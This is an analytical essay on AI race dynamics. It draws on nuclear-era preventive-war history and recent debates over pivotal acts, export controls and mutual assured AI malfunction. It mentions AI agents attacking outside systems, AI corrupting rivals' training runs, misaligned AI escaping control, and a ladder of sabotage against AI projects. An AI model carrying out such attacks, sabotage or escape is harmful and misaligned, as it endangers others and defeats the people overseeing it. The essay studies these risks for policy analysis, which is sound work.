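Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, Russell, Winston Churchill and others reasoned that Stalin should be stopped by force while he was weak, as Hitler should have been.

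Gentile studied American planning for preventive war and finds that the idea became widespread after 1945. Leaders were often cryptic about it, because many Americans believed their country should never strike first. Officials who spoke openly got into trouble. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called for a war to bring about peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. A few days later the air force suspended a general who had told a newspaper he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week.

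The United States also tried to stop the rivalry by agreement. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority to control all dangerous atomic work, inspect every country and punish violators. No state could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and would not give up its own veto. The Baruch Plan would also have left the Americans the only ones who knew how to make a bomb. An AI leader that offered its rivals a similar bargain would probably meet the same suspicion.

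Washington had practical reasons for not attacking. In May 1949 a military committee reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of western Europe. American intelligence also thought there was more time, and gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

American officials were still tempted by preventive war after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In *A "Wasting Asset"*, a study of American strategy from 1949 to 1954, the historian Marc Trachtenberg showed that officials saw their nuclear superiority as temporary and discussed what to do while they still had it. He believes the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars think, according to a review by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians of diplomacy. In a 1953 memorandum, President Dwight Eisenhower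 wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best possible moment. He publicly ruled out preventive war the following year.

The years after the American nuclear monopoly ended are a better test of restraint than the monopoly years. By the end of 1953 the United States had almost ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, so a shortage of bombs no longer explains why it held back. Moral objections, the danger to Europe and the difficulty of occupying a defeated Soviet Union all counted against a war, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

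### When states have attacked

States sometimes strike a rival's nuclear programme. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) studied such attacks between 1941 and 2000, including ones that governments considered but did not carry out. They found that a state was more likely to attack, or to consider it, if it had fought the target before, if the two had very different foreign policies, or if the target was highly autocratic. The table lists some well-known cases, including two from after 2000.

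| Nuclear programme | What a rival did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed a reactor | Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | Syria did not retaliate |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed several sites | Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base |

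The countries that suffered these attacks were much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons. This suggests that a leading state might attack an AI project in a small country but would be much more careful with China's. Iraq's response also shows that destroying one site can make the target more determined.

The comparison with AI fails in at least two ways. Atomic bombs could stop a rival only by killing a great many people, but a very capable AI might corrupt a rival's training runs without hurting anyone. That would remove much of the moral objection and military risk that held Washington back. A leader in AI would also have a motive that Washington lacked, because a rival's misaligned AI might escape its makers' control, which the Soviet bomb could not do. Even a leader with no wish to dominate could therefore want to stop a careless competitor.

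Other differences make action less likely. The bomb belonged to a government with an army, but companies lead in AI, and their closest rivals are often in the same country. A company that attacked a rival would have to hide the attack from its own government or get its support. American leaders had four years to decide, while an AI company's lead may last only months. The United States and China, the two states that could lead in AI, both already have nuclear weapons.

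### What AI's leaders have said they would do

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival project and start assisting it if the project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help, and a greedy developer in that position could always judge its rivals too careless.

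Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Its adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the offer than competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period after the Soviet Union collapsed. By September 2026, he also wanted democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

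In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case for an American lead. He expected superintelligence to give its owner complete military dominance. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated a large Iraqi army after only 100 hours of ground fighting. He wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to spend part of its lead on alignment. Under his plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted safety rules.

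The physicist Max Tegmark replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), calling the coalition's plan a suicide race. His main premise was that researchers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If so, whoever built it first would lose control of it, and it would not matter which country led. He proposed that the United States and China each forbid their own companies to build AI they could not control, since neither government wants to lose power to a machine. Both countries could keep developing more limited AI tools and later press others to adopt the same rules.

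The disagreement is largely about whether researchers will solve alignment in time. If they do, Tegmark's main objection to the coalition no longer holds, though the danger of war remains. Otherwise, a lead is useful only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both described a bargain that the weaker side would find hard to refuse, much like the one Baruch offered. Neither proposed that one company should attack another.

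### The dispute over pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a bargain would be too slow. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argued that once one group can build an AGI that could destroy the world, several others will be able to within a few years, and at least one of them will be careless. He concluded that the first group has to use its AGI for a pivotal act that stops all the others. His example was an AI that destroys the world's specialised AI chips. He said this only illustrated how drastic the act would have to be, and was not what he would actually choose.

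Yudkowsky also thought that any AI capable of stopping everyone else would be dangerous, so the group would have to trust a dangerous system the first time it used one in earnest. The plan therefore depends on alignment, but only on enough for a single task. In 2023 he instead called for an international ban on large training runs, and said that states should be willing to destroy a data centre that broke it.

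Critch, who told the story of the production web, argued against such plans in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. If a company plans to shut down every other project by force, the others have reason to fear it, so they will share less, trust it less and hurry to finish first. The plan also harms the company itself, because staff who expect to impose their will on the world have to keep secrets and find it harder to work with outsiders. He thinks the company could use its lead to demonstrate the danger convincingly and help governments and other institutions enforce limits, rather than acting alone.

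Yudkowsky would reply that institutions are too slow and that some governments would not be persuaded. Events in 2026 partly support each side. The leaders called for limits within weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, but by the end of the year no law restricted the speed of development.

A greedy leader would look at the matter differently from both of them. Consider an invented example. A leader is worth 40 if its rivals carry on and 100 if it stops them all. If it tries and fails, they retaliate, and it ends up at −100. Trying is better than waiting when its chance of success, s, satisfies

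100s − 100(1 − s) > 40,

which means a chance above 70 per cent. That describes a state, which has a great deal to lose. A company's worst result is bankruptcy, with a value of 0. It should try whenever 100s is more than 40, or at any chance above 40 per cent.

| What the leader is worth if it waits | Chance of success a state needs | Chance of success a company needs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70% | 40% |
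| 10 | 55% | 10% |

The lower row describes a leader that expects its rivals to overtake it soon. Both thresholds are lower, so a leader is most tempted to stop its rivals when it is about to lose its lead. Some American officials felt this temptation in the early 1950s. Solving intent alignment would raise the chance of success. The arithmetic leaves out the harm to other people, which would be the main deterrent for someone more scrupulous.

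The example leaves out the government's response. Directors who tried this could go to prison, which would deter them even if bankruptcy did not. A company is therefore more likely to start with cheap, legal steps.

### Smaller steps against rivals

AI companies already take steps that can each slow a rival a little. Most of these steps have both a safety reason and a commercial one.

Companies have restricted rivals' access to their models. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the access of Windsurf, a coding company that OpenAI was reported to be buying. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude, accusing OpenAI staff of breaking the terms of use, but still allowed access for safety tests. Both decisions look commercially motivated.

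The motives were more mixed in September 2025, when Anthropic barred companies with majority owners in China and other unsupported countries from using Claude. It said that such companies might have to share data with their governments or help their armed forces, and that they could use Claude to improve their own AI and compete with American firms. Anthropic says the ban cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. That is evidence of a motive other than immediate profit, but a greedy company might also give up sales to slow a future competitor.

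OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had done this. The ban has a safety justification, because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But it also applies to competitors with excellent safeguards, so the simpler explanation is that the companies are protecting their investment. They lose almost nothing by imposing the ban, and they find it hard to enforce.

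Supporting export controls goes further, because it means asking a government to slow a whole country. In January 2025 Amodei argued that if China could not get millions of advanced chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful AI, at least for a time. He added that they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help to build better AI. No other head of a leading company has come closer to recommending that the leader make its lead permanent. He presented this as protection against an authoritarian government with powerful AI. The controls would also help Anthropic, which loses little from them because it sells nothing in China.

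Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues quote him as an example of a wider American belief that a race is already under way. They also point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The government has therefore not consistently tried to hold China back, partly because chip makers earn money from the sales.

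Restricting the release of the strongest systems, as Anthropic did with Mythos, has the clearest safety motive, but it also keeps competitors from studying a model or training on its answers. If AI does more of the research, a company could prefer to keep its best systems to itself. This would slow rivals more than any of the other steps, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the company was restricting access for safety or to stay ahead.

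These steps fall far short of a pivotal act, but they show that a leader will act against its rivals when doing so is lawful and unlikely to provoke retaliation.

### Sabotage by those who are behind

Rivals may not wait for the leader to act. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage any project that seems likely to give one country control of superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that has discouraged nuclear war. Rivals have reason to act because the leader could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and gain the power to dominate them.

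They describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

1. Spies learn what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the model or the chips, so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres, their cooling or their power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

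No one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially critical of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence in a remote desert compound. Satellites would easily find it, many of its best researchers would be Chinese citizens, and China would not wait quietly for it to succeed.

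If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the threat of attack can slow even an unregulated race, because it works without a treaty. States would only have to recognise their situation, and the resulting stalemate could delay superintelligence. The authors do not expect it to last for decades. They want states to make it safer by agreeing which actions would provoke which attacks, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. AI inspectors might one day do this without revealing a company's secrets. All these measures need cooperation, which an unregulated race does not provide.

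Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three researchers at RAND, doubt that the threat would work. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), their early response to the proposal, they argue that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that neither could be sure how close the other was to superintelligence, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. Both would have a reason to hurry, because a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the attack. Mazarr restates these objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

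They also think the analogy with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Nuclear peace depended on each side knowing that the other could still retaliate after a first strike. Sabotage deterrence instead requires each side to be ready to strike first at any time. The RAND researchers fear that both sides would watch each other with near paranoia and start a war by mistake.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that the scheme depends on observing a rival's progress, which is harder than its designers admit. Suppose that one project in 20 is close to superintelligence, and that spies identify 90 per cent of those but also wrongly suspect 10 per cent of the others. Only about a third of the projects they report would be close to superintelligence, so a government that attacked every reported project would be wrong about twice as often as it was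 right.

The RAND objection is stronger against the upper rungs of the ladder than the lower ones. A government might see a 40 per cent chance that its rival's project will end its independence, and think an attack would halve that chance. If it considers nuclear war as bad as losing its independence, the attack makes sense only if it raises the risk of such a war by less than 20 percentage points. Missile strikes on another nuclear power might well raise the risk by more than that, while secretly sabotaging a training run might raise it by much less. But secret sabotage may delay a project by only weeks or months, so it is more likely to slow a leader than to deter it.

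A leader could also sabotage its rivals. It would probably have better hacking tools, and its rivals would have fewer data centres to attack. Sabotage might therefore keep the leader ahead instead of producing a stalemate. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that every major power would remain able to do serious damage, which is less certain once one side's AI is far more capable.

Mazarr would rather remove the reasons for attacking. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and much earlier in some fields than in others, so there would be no single moment when one country wins. The United States and China could then promise not to attack each other's AI projects, closely monitor each other's progress and avoid falling far behind. Above all, he wants each country to spread out and protect its data centres and infrastructure so that no attack could succeed completely. *The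 AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

This advice depends on progress being slow. Mazarr accepts that states might act dangerously if they believed a sudden change was coming, whether or not they were right. The rapid acceleration that Amodei reported in 2026 makes such a belief easier to hold. Well-protected data centres would also make it harder to stop a project that really was about to lose control of its AI.

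### Whether a bid for dominance defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and ask how the United States could reach it without China attacking it. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, but a project of that size uses too much power, too many chips and too many people to stay secret. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

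If Chinese spies can steal the research, the United States gains no lasting lead, and if they cannot, China has more reason to use force. A leader that overcame its rivals would still have to control its AI, and would then have to prevent the few people in charge of the AI from taking over their own country. A race increases the danger of such a takeover because the project has to move quickly and in secret.

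Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing nevertheless looks sensible. The United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, and the United States regards that as equally bad. It therefore builds. Their example does not include war, and adding it can change the answer. If building also brings a risk, w, of an equally disastrous war before the system is finished, the total risk is

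1 − 0.9(1 − w).

This exceeds 20 per cent once w is above about 11 per cent. An agreement could also change the answer by cutting the chance that China builds superintelligence to less than 10 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the stag hunt between the two states with payoffs of 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both race. A state that cooperates alone gets 0 and its rival gets 2. (The published table has the 0 and the 2 reversed, which would contradict their argument.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This threshold is low only because racing against a restrained rival is worth just 2. A state that expected to dominate the world safely would value that outcome far more, and would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

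Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are less sure that a rival would attack. States have often gone to war because they feared another was about to become much stronger. But officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, cyberattacks might not be enough, and it is hard to imagine a country risking nuclear war over data centres that seem harmless. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would grow if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. They compare this to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to keep Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is another possible cause of war.

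They also doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence first, and then either accept American terms or be disarmed with tolerable losses. The American government would have to want a safety agreement once it had won, and not use the same power against its own citizens. They repeat the warning from *Against racing to AGI* that talk of a race could start one.

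A leader that mainly fears a rival's accident could share its solution to alignment instead of stopping the rival. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think that any state that solves alignment would have a similar reason to share the solution. Sharing would protect everyone from a rival's misaligned AI without an attack. But it would also give the rival a more reliable weapon, since an AI that obeys its owners is more useful in a war. A greedy leader would therefore share the solution only if it feared its rival's mistakes more than its rival's success.
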